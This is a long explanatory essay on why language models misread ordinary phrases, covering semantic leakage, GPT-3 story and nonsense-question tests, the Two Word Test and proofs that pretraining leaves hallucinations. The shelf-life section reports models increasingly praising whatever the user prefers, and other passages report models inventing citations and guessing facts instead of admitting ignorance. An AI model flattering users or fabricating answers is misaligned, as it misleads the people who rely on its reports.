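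A model can also avoid leakage because it responds too little to context. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest model generally leaked least, although the rate didn't rise steadily with size. But that model often wrote the same continuation whatever came before. Whether the house was black, green, brown or orange, the woman in the next sentence saw a tree in the yard. Leakage looks like a side effect of the sensitivity to context that lets a model tell river banks from financial ones.

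Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested in *Guilt by Association* whether an answer like the school bus driver could be a guess about the man, since somebody who loves yellow might enjoy the job. They gave the preference to someone else: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine of their models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

They found the same with gender. In four models without post-training, when a person in the text merely walked past a shop associated with one gender, such as a cosmetics store, the matching pronoun became more likely as the next word. The shift averaged 0.66 in log-odds across the gendered settings they tried, which nearly doubles the odds, and was 81% as large as when the person engaged with the setting. A word's presence in the text is enough to shift the prediction, even when the word belongs to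 a different part of the scene.

None of these studies tested the throwing question, so what follows is inference. In "What is the difference between throwing a ball and throwing up?", "ball" belongs to the other half of the comparison, much as the koalas belong to Henry. If leakage occurs here, the word should still push the answer towards sport, and so towards throwing upwards. A push as large as the one from the shops would raise the invented score for "propel" from 1 to 1.66 and its share from 12% to about 21%, with "vomit" still well ahead.

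The real effect is probably smaller. A leakage prompt leaves the answer open, such as a stranger's favourite food, whereas "throwing up" has a well-established meaning. Asking for the difference between the two phrases also suggests that they are unlike each other. A mild leak might only lead the model to define the phrase correctly but use a footballer who feels sick as the example.

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities could check this by replacing "a ball" with "a party" and comparing the probability of "vomiting" in the two replies. Reversing the question would also help. In "What is the difference between throwing up and throwing a ball?", "ball" comes after "up" and so can't affect its vector. Any remaining influence from "ball" would have to come through the tokens of the answer.

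## What tests of simple meaning contrasts have found

Since 2020, researchers and hobbyists have asked language models simple questions to test whether the models understand ordinary words. The results are hard to interpret because a wrong answer may come from misreading a phrase, lacking a fact, or failing to use information the model had, and many tests record only that the answer was wrong. The more useful tests check the same thing in more than one way.

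### Stories for GPT-3

Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories and judged how it continued them. They counted reasonable continuations as successes, clearly unreasonable ones as failures, and those that were nearly right or barely possible as flawed. Their 157 tests produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations.

In one of the stories, which comes from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis, you and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack, and you say you'll buy him a top. Penny tells you not to, because Jack already has one, and the prompt ends with "He will make you". The intended ending is that Jack will make you take the top back. At temperature zero, GPT-3 continued with "a top", meaning that Jack would make one for you. At the looser setting, it wrote that Jack would make you feel bad, which counted as a success. Marcus and Davis wondered whether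 ending on "make you" was unfairly difficult, so they tried a version that ended earlier. GPT-3 failed that one at both settings. In one continuation, Penny says that Jack has a top and then that he will get a top.

GPT-3 failed to track who already had a top and why Penny was objecting. The example doesn't test word senses, even though "top" can mean a spinning toy or a piece of clothing, because all four continuations work equally well, or equally badly, with either sense.

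Two other stories come closer to the throwing question. In one, a defence lawyer finds that his suit trousers are badly stained, but he owns a clean and stylish bathing suit. At both settings, GPT-3 continued the story with him wearing the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis blame the wording of the prompt, which presents the bathing suit as a real alternative, and the shared word "suit" may have helped. In the other, a dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3's continuation removed the door by cutting it in half with a table saw, which is built into a workbench and can't cut a standing door. The prompt didn't mention a table saw, and GPT-3 perhaps produced the phrase because "table" was already in the story.

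Missing facts are harder to identify. In another group of stories, you absentmindedly add something to your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. At temperature zero, GPT-3 continued the story with you in hospital if you had added bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and with you dead if you had added grape juice. Marcus and Davis comment that GPT-3 seems to assume that grape juice is a poison, even though the web has plenty of recipes that combine it with cranberry. That would be a missing fact, but the story resembles an accidental poisoning, and GPT-3 may simply have continued that plot. Asking it directly whether grape juice is poisonous would have helped to separate the two explanations.

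The totals are a poor measure of how often GPT-3 failed, and Marcus and Davis themselves call them "essentially meaningless". They wrote the stories to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every story that the game continued sensibly and kept no record of how many there were. If the game and GPT-3 had behaved identically, GPT-3 would have failed on every remaining story, so its 71 successes mostly show that the two behaved differently.

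Critics also disputed how GPT-3's answers were marked. In one story, you try to drink cold tomato soup using your eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued that you have to ask your neighbour to share his spoon. This was marked as a failure because nobody in a restaurant does that. But the opening is also strange, so a strange continuation is arguably right, since GPT-3 had been asked for a story and not for the most sensible thing to do.

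One comparison within the list is less affected by how the prompts were selected. For the first 67 prompts that Marcus and Davis ran at both settings, the two runs got different marks 33 times, and temperature zero had the better mark in 28 of those cases. So for about half the prompts, GPT-3's mark depended on the sampling settings. The higher-temperature setting also discouraged repetition, so randomness isn't the only difference. The higher-temperature run often started well and then drifted off topic. In one example, it wrote that a man who had stirred his lemonade with a cigarette founded the Cremation Association of North America.

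Another 18 of the 67 prompts failed at both settings, so unlucky sampling is a poor explanation for them. They include four stories about an astronaut who watches an eclipse from the Moon. GPT-3 had her see the Earth from the far side of the Moon, where the Earth is never visible. Either the model lacked the facts or it couldn't combine them, and we can't tell which from a story continuation.

Reruns by other people showed how much the framing mattered. Marcus had earlier published a set of examples that GPT-2, the previous model in the series, got wrong. In one rerun, the prompt introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers questions correctly, and GPT-3, speaking as Hawking, got most of the questions right. It answered that three plates with one cookie on each hold eight cookies, but then wrote the questioner's next line as well, an objection that the answer was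 three. This is a small piece of evidence for the third route, in which the model has the right information available but produces something else.

### "Yo be real"

The next dispute, in 2022, was about whether GPT-3 could tell a sensible question from a meaningless one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked it nonsense questions, and it answered them as if they made sense. For example, it gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter took such answers as evidence that GPT-3 couldn't tell the difference.

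A LessWrong forum user called "rictic" replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*. His prompt told GPT-3 to answer real questions but to say "yo be real" if a question was nonsense. He flipped a coin before each question to decide which kind to ask, and published everything from his only attempt. GPT-3 reliably separated Hofstadter and Bender's questions from the sensible ones.

This is good evidence against Hofstadter's inference, but not yet of a general ability to tell nonsense from sensible questions. If one added instruction is enough to stop the invented answers, the model already had some way to distinguish the questions but didn't use it. The original questions gave no hint that refusing was acceptable. The Channel record therefore has the form of a fabrication, but GPT-3 did not produce it simply because it failed to distinguish the question from a sensible one.

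Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sensible questions from nonsense. He also thought the prompt was flawed, because people say things like "yo be real" both when a question makes no sense and when nobody could be expected to know the answer. So he told GPT-3 to answer the question, say "I don't know" if it was meaningful but the answer was unknown, or say "yo be real" if it was nonsense. He included an example of each in the prompt. For the nonsense example, he asked how many pieces of sound there are in a typical cumulonimbus cloud.

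His suspicion was partly right. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, an odd question with a plain answer (no, there are nine muses and eight planets). It gave the same response to a question about Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also responded "I don't know" to some very easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven questions outright and got five right. One mistake was predicting a solar eclipse in Buffalo on 7 April 2024 as well as on 8 April, the correct date.

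Davis concluded that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and he acknowledged that his sample was very small. He also ran some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, which didn't offer "I don't know" as an option. Where GPT-3 had chosen "I don't know" before, it now gave a wrong answer, so the prompt affected whether it made things up even though its knowledge hadn't changed.

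Commenters on rictic's post disagreed about why GPT-3 needed to be told. One thought its training text made it unlikely to say "I don't know" unprompted. Another doubted this, because people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time, and added that later chatbots still made things up even after post-training that presumably favoured admitting ignorance. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, which excerpts a podcast interview posted in June 2023, presents him as having reversed his earlier criticism of the technology.

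### Beach balls and ball beaches

All of these tests used a few dozen hand-written prompts. *The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023) used 1,768 phrases and compared the model's answers with human ones. Each phrase consists of two nouns, such as "beach ball" or "ball beach", and the model has to judge how meaningful it is as a single concept. The model can't rule out "ball beach" by grammar alone, as it could "ball red", because English allows one noun to follow another but normally puts an adjective before its noun.

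The phrases came from an earlier experiment by Graves and colleagues, who combined 500 common nouns, looked for the pairs that occur in real text, and reversed many of them to get nonsense. The 150 people in that experiment rated the phrases from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (makes complete sense). Riccardi and Desai removed 392 phrases with middling average ratings and gave the rest to the April 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

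Riccardi and Desai used the mean and spread of the human ratings to simulate 10,000 human answers to each phrase. A model failed on a phrase if there was less than a 5% probability that its rating came from the distribution of simulated answers. An ordinary person should therefore fail on roughly one phrase in twenty. Bard, for example, failed on "the dog sled" because it rated the phrase as much less meaningful than nearly anyone would, and GPT-3.5 failed on "the cake apple" because it rated that phrase as much more meaningful than nearly anyone would.

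Another version allowed only two answers, "makes sense" and "nonsense", because models often have trouble with numerical scales. The accuracy figures in the table are for that version. Each is the average of the share of meaningful phrases the model accepted and the share of nonsense phrases it rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Failed ratings, all phrases | Failed ratings, 868 phrases people agreed on most | Two-answer accuracy, all phrases | Two-answer accuracy, 868 phrases |
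|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 42.7% | 57.9% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.3% | 62.4% | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 23.2% | 81% | 90% |

GPT-3.5 tended to accept everything as meaningful. GPT-4 did better almost entirely because it recognised more nonsense, which is the harder half of the task for a system trained on almost nothing but sensible text. Riccardi and Desai raise this point about training, but answer that people also read almost only sensible text and still find the task easy.

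Riccardi and Desai conclude that the weakness lies in the models' knowledge of meaning and not in their ability to reason with it, but the results don't quite support that. On the phrases people agreed about most, GPT-4 gave an abnormal rating to nearly a quarter but got 90% right when it only had to choose between two answers, so at least part of the trouble was with using the scale. The instructions also affected the ratings. The examples in the original prompt showed only 0, 2 and 4, so the models hardly used 1 and 3. Riccardi and Desai added two more examples to fix this, but all three models still rated most phrases 2 or 3.

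A wrong judgement here can have more than one cause. A model that accepts "ball beach" may have failed to interpret the phrase, or may have interpreted it as a beach covered in balls. People can interpret it that way too, but they seem to take the instructions as asking whether the phrase names a familiar sort of thing. A follow-up question, such as "What is a ball beach?", would have shown the difference. Without one, the test can detect that something is wrong with how a model combines two words, but not whether the model misread the phrase, lacked a fact, or interpreted the task differently.

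The test is still relevant to "throw up". Riccardi and Desai point out that people learn some phrases, like "sea lion", as single units made of unrelated words, and build others, like "mountain stream", from their parts. A model that built "sea lion" from its parts would get a lion that lives in the sea, much as the model in the throwing example got a throw that goes up.

### Misleading company

The FOOL dataset, one of two tests from 2024 that target misreading more directly, takes words that have unrelated meanings and puts some of them into sentences where the other words suggest the wrong meaning. Models did worse on these misleading sentences than on ordinary ones. On one set of misleading sentences, GPT-4o did worse than BERT-large and T5-large, which are much smaller and older. A model that gets a word right in ordinary sentences but wrong in misleading ones must have had both meanings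 available, so a missing fact doesn't explain the error.

The other test uses sentences like "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino". Sneezing doesn't normally move things, so the reader infers the motion from the pattern of the whole sentence, which linguists call the caused-motion construction. In the test, a model answers whether the foam moved, first with "sneeze" as the verb and then with "throw". A model that is right only with "throw" can recognize that foam moved, but hasn't inferred the motion from the pattern. Models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral all had difficulty making this inference. "Throw up" requires the reverse, because the model has to ignore the motion that "throw" usually implies.

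By 2026, the questions that models got wrong were mostly of a different kind. In one that circulated widely that year, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. Some models recommended walking, often mentioning exercise and fuel. Others recommended driving because the car has to be at the car wash.

A model that recommends walking has misread that question, but it has not made a sense error, because no word in the question has an unusual meaning. The wording resembles many questions about short trips, for which walking is the sensible answer, and the model answers one of those instead. The mistake also fits the third route, because the model surely has the fact that a car wash washes cars, which would have corrected the answer, but did not use it.

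*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) deliberately tested for this third kind of failure, using questions that set reasoning against a model's prior expectations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main finding was that models from all four families sometimes failed to use knowledge they had. A Gemini model helped write some of the questions, which could have given Gemini an advantage or a handicap. The comparison between families is therefore not very reliable, but the main finding doesn't depend on it.

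### How long a weakness lasts

Old failures are a poor guide to current models. To measure how poor, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to see how the effect changed with the model's release date.

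They expressed the remaining strength of each effect as a fraction of the original, where 1 means as strong as in the first paper and 0 means no effect. A finding counts as expired if its trend line had fallen to 0.2 or less by September 2026.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations |
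| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in niche fields |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely fabricated citations, though some models still do.

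*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, puts the average life of a weakness at about 16 months. Queen and Zou estimate a time of expiry only for findings that did expire, so this average leaves out the 28 that hadn't. The article also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication, so a newly reported weakness is more likely than not to last that long in some form.

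How long these problems last also varies widely. Models stopped thinking too long about simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the first report, while a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

The verdicts describe a trend across models, so a finding can be judged expired while the effect stays strong in a particular model. The best-known expired failures, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", have little to do with choosing between two meanings of a phrase, as the throwing question requires. Sense errors have probably become rarer too, but that inference rests only on analogy.

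Publication delays make the older results look more current than they are. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) counted 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the models had a median age of 15.6 months when the work appeared online. More than two-thirds of the 2026 publications dealt with models at least a year old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 journal article reporting that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not object to the study's design, but he does object to drawing general conclusions about AI from it.

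### Gaps, or no understanding at all?

Some people conclude from errors like these that the model doesn't understand language, because it has learned which words go together but nothing about what they refer to. Others see the errors as gaps that larger models and better training close. Riccardi and Desai cite a 2022 survey where 51% of the researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language.

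The argument that language models lack understanding doesn't rest on tests alone. Riccardi and Desai summarise it as the claim that models learn to map words to other words but never to the world, and so can't understand the objects and events that words stand for. On this view, a correct answer about vomiting proves nothing, because a model can produce the right words without any grasp of nausea. No test result could refute such an argument. Riccardi and Desai recognise this problem and propose a fair solution. They write that if a system could match people on every task, the claim that it lacks real understanding would be unconvincing. If it does lack understanding, somebody ought to be able to build a test that people pass and it fails.

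By that standard, the case that language models lack understanding has weakened with almost every new model. Marcus and Davis wrote that the story about the top was still beyond AI language technology nearly fifty years after Charniak's thesis, although GPT-3 had already produced one acceptable ending. Hofstadter's nonsense questions no longer drew nonsensical answers once the prompt allowed for nonsense. On the two-answer version of the Two Word Test, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-3.5 scored 59% and GPT-4 scored 81%. If text couldn't teach what the models were missing, more training on mostly text probably wouldn't have removed so many of these failures.

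Those who believe in gaps also have a problem, because famous failures are the easiest to fix. Once a question has circulated online, the right answer is in the next model's training text, and the developers have probably seen it too. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which developers are likely to have noticed. An expired finding might therefore reflect a general improvement or a patch for that one failure, and the 44% figure doesn't measure how much each contributed.

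Rewording a question can show whether a model has learned more than the answer. A model that has merely picked up the answer to the car-wash question should still go wrong if the errand is to take a bicycle to the repair shop next door. All four model families failed to use knowledge they had, which suggests that at least some models would have failed such variants in mid-2026. Three of Queen and Zou's 50 effects also grew, so not every trend is an improvement. One of the three, praise that follows the user's preference, could well be a product of training, because people tend to reward answers they like, and more training that rewards a fault won't fix it.

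The test results favour the view that these failures are gaps, but not the idea that the gaps close by themselves. The kind of errors that remain also counts against the idea that models have no grasp of the meanings involved. A model with no grasp of a meaning should fail however the question is worded, but the recent failures mostly depend on the wording, and the same model does well when asked about the missing fact directly.

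A model that fails to account for the car may still know what a car wash is. When psychologists ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Their mistake doesn't mean they don't understand the story. Like the model, they gave a familiar answer to a familiar-looking question before the relevant fact could affect their response.

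## Why learning from text leaves some false statements

Models give some false answers because they repeat common errors from the web. But Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining would leave errors even if every document in the training text were true.

A model could avoid all false claims by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting only documents from an error-free training text. But such a model would fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of language as a whole, including text outside the training sample. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to prove that a model that does this well will still produce errors.

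### Recognising valid answers and producing them

The proof starts from a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid, where the task is to mark question-and-answer pairs as valid or not. Half of the pairs are valid and appear in proportion to their frequency in real language. The other half have a plausible wrong answer, chosen at random.

A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every possible answer a probability. An answer counts as "valid" if its probability is above a cut-off, and as "not valid" otherwise. If the model can't separate right answers from wrong ones in this way, it will also produce wrong ones when it writes. The exact relation is

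err ≥ 2 × iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong.
- iiv is the share of test pairs that the model marks incorrectly.
- |V| is the largest number of valid answers that any question has.
- |E| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has. The cut-off is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the answers above the cut-off and add up their probabilities, once according to the model and once according to real language. δ is the difference between the two totals.

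Suppose people ask about ten birthdays equally often, and the usual reply is a date. The model has learned eight but has never seen the other two, so for those it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date for the two unknown birthdays gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off, so the model rejects them all, including the right ones. Right answers make up half of the test and the model rejects a fifth of them, so iiv is 10%. The answers above the cut-off are the eight known birthdays, which hold 80% of the probability both in the model and in real language, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% minus 1/364, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365 of 20%, or about 19.9%.

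The proof treats answers above and below the cut-off separately. The test rarely includes any particular wrong answer, and a model that puts one above the cut-off produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which is where the 2 comes from. Below the cut-off, the model's mistakes are valid answers to which it gives too little probability. If δ is zero, the answers below the cut-off have the same total probability in the model as in real language. But the model gives each valid answer there a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that total must go to wrong answers.

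If the model in the example replied "I don't know" about the two unknown birthdays, it would make no errors. The bound would still hold, because δ would rise to 20% and make the bound negative. A model that always guessed 1 January for those two would also have a δ of 20%, and would probably be wrong both times. Poor calibration therefore allows a model to avoid errors but doesn't guarantee that it will.

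The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining discourages "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates receives a penalty of about 5.9 each time the text gives one of the unknown birthdays. If it instead put 99% on "I don't know" and divided the last 1% evenly among the dates, the penalty would be about 10.5. Kalai and colleagues make the general point by considering an adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of everything above the cut-off. δ is exactly the slope of the average penalty as this adjustment varies. If δ isn't zero, adjusting in one direction would reduce the penalty, so a network flexible enough to make the adjustment should end pretraining with a small δ.

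The proof assumes error-free training text and questions drawn from the same distribution as in training. False text or unfamiliar questions would probably cause more errors. The proof applies only to the model as it is after pretraining, before any post-training. In a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute the errors that remain after post-training largely to tests that reward guessing.

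### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A birthday can't be worked out from other facts about a person, so a model that hasn't seen it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary.

Nobody can count the facts that a training text leaves out, but a method due to Alan Turing uses the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once to estimate how often the missing facts will come up. Suppose there are *N* examples, each mentioning a certain fact with probability *q*. The chance that all *N* miss the fact and the next one mentions it is *q*(1 − *q*)^*N*. The fact's expected contribution to the share of one-off examples is *q*(1 − *q*)^(*N* − 1). For a rare fact the two are almost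 equal, so the share of one-off examples is a good estimate of how often missing facts will come up.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should therefore get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors don't have to fall on the birthdays that appeared once, which the model may have memorised. They fall mainly on those that never appeared. With the corrections included, the bound is

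err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears once with an answer. It holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, it gives about 18%. With ten thousand examples the correction for sample size alone is about 90 percentage points, and the bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that gets close to the floor. It memorises every answer it has seen and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers to the other questions.

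The idea comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), whose version did not include questions or the answer "I don't know". Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of these posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. More text may not help much, because in many collections the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

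By the same reasoning, Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to make a model invent facts of a kind that appears repeatedly in its training text, or to get wrong things that follow rules, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523. They count references to books and articles as repeated, since even an uncited paper appears on its author's CV and in several indexes. The notorious invented references of early chatbots therefore need another explanation, such as a network too small to store all the real ones. The same may be true of invented legal precedents, at least for courts whose cases other documents mention often.

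Experiments support the general direction of the bound more than its exact form. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the numerical relation between one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models, concentrating probability on well-learned facts, as the theory suggests is possible.

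Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucination altogether by giving up calibration. They found that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, it almost never can if it ever produces a statement outside its training text. Suppose there are at most a thousand true statements and a million statements that the model hasn't seen. If the model gives any unseen statement some probability, there is at least a 99.9% chance that it gives some probability to a false one.

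This assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums and for most sentences about familiar words. A model may never have seen "The goalkeeper threw up behind the left-hand post", but it can work out that this doesn't mean he threw a post. Das and Srivastava tested the idea with very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' output that consisted of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided whether the text could be a review, so the experiment measured nonsense more than falsehood.

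### A model that sees two words

Some errors occur because the model can't represent a pattern, however much text it sees. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a standard design in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. They give two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind" and "his mind".

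In both cases the last two words are "out of", so the model has to give the same probabilities for the next word. If it gives "her" 70% and "his" 30%, it is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% of the time after "He". The average is 50%, and any other split gives the same result.

The earlier bound is no use here, because with one right and one wrong answer |V|/|E| is 1. Kalai and colleagues prove another for multiple-choice questions with a single right answer:

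err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × opt

*C* is the smallest number of choices for any question, and opt is the lowest error rate on Is-It-Valid that any model of the given type can reach. With two choices and a trigram model, opt is 1/2 because the model can't distinguish the openings, so the bound is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 50%. This bound doesn't depend on calibration.

A longer window would solve the problem in principle, but a model that counts word sequences would need eight words of context to include "He". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10³² possible eight-word sequences, and hardly any would appear in training. Transformers avoid this problem because they don't have to store each sequence separately.

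A model can also fit a pattern poorly even though models of its type could represent it. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably counts one D. The two models probably had similar training data, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the error.

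### What this predicts for "throwing up"

The meaning of "throw up" is arbitrary, much like a birthday, since nobody could work out "vomit" from "throw" and "up". Unlike a birthday, which may appear in a single obituary, this sense of "throw up" appears all over the web, in medical advice, novels and complaints about restaurants. The share of its uses that appear only once is practically zero, so the bound for arbitrary facts predicts almost no error. The bound would predict more error for a regional idiom that appears only once or twice in a large training text.

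A weak model explains the mistake much better. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it treats "Throwing up means" the same as "Growing up means" and might well continue by saying that throwing up means becoming an adult. It would also give the same probabilities to continuations of "The juggler threw it up and" and "The sick dog threw it up and", although the first is about tossing an object and the second is about vomiting.

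A transformer can use the words about the juggler and the dog, so no such limit applies to it. A small or early one may still use them poorly, as Gemma 2 did when a few irrelevant sentences caused it to confuse which kind of bank was meant. A large current model should rarely give the false reply because of missing facts or a lack of capacity. But the question is a little unusual, and Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions as a separate source of errors. Their example is whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

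### When the familiar answer wins

A model can have the facts and the capacity to use them but still give an answer that the question rules out, because that answer resembles something more common in its training text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a prompt that describes someone who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether it was Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but text about relativity nearly always mentions Einstein, so a model might answer Einstein despite the "not".

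The accompanying theorem is roughly that if the misleading association is fifty times as common in the training text as the correct one, the wrong answer is at least fifty times as probable. But the theorem is less informative than the test results, because it assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

The larger of the two tests has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. In the main version, the model gets only the two names and has to recall the rest. In a control version, it also gets both scientists' profiles. Two separate questions check whether the model knows how the deciding fact applies to each scientist. None of the models could search the web.

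| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
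| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

Knowing both facts helped Claude at the low setting, which chose the wrong scientist 19% of the time when it knew them and 40% of the time when it didn't. But cases where a model got both checks wrong, and so knew neither fact, made up at most 5.5% of any model's errors. The models made almost no errors when they were given the profiles, so they could compare two people but had trouble recalling the right fact at the right moment.

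The second test has 500 everyday choices, and each prompt includes the fact that decides the answer. In one question, a mechanic needs to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. One model recommended walking. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions were designed to mislead the models, so these results don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

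It is less clear that frequency causes the errors. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they used fame as a substitute for frequency, measured by the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply preferred famous names. GPT at the high setting erred on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. The researchers suggest that the errors come from particular associations, such as a person with a prize or a university, and not from fame in general. That is plausible, but they didn't measure those associations.

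If familiar associations do have this effect, they would usually help with "throwing up", because vomiting is by far the phrase's more familiar meaning. They would do more harm when the phrase refers to tossing something upward. For example, a model might read that a juggler threw up three oranges and respond as if he had vomited.

### Can a model ever be free of hallucination?

Some researchers make a much stronger claim, that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. The best-known proof comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It rests on five premises:

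1. A language model is a computable function, meaning a program that eventually returns an output for every possible input.
2. Each input has exactly one correct output, given by a "ground truth" function.
3. The ground truth can be any function that a computer could calculate.
4. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.
5. This formal world is part of the real world, so what is inevitable there is inevitable here.

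The proof uses diagonalisation, the method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It applies to any collection of models that a program could list, such as all those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. We number every model at every stage of its training, and every possible question. We then choose the ground truth so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model gets infinitely many wrong. The argument also works for any single computable model, because the list can contain just one model.

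The mathematics is sound, but the proof's ground truth depends on the models' answers. If a model correctly defined "throwing up" as vomiting, the construction could count that answer as wrong. The real meaning of "throwing up" doesn't depend on what a model answers, so the proof is weak support for claims about the real world. Xu and colleagues do give natural tasks that no model with limited running time can complete, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. At *n* = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings. A model that stops halfway has failed the task, but few people would call that a hallucination.

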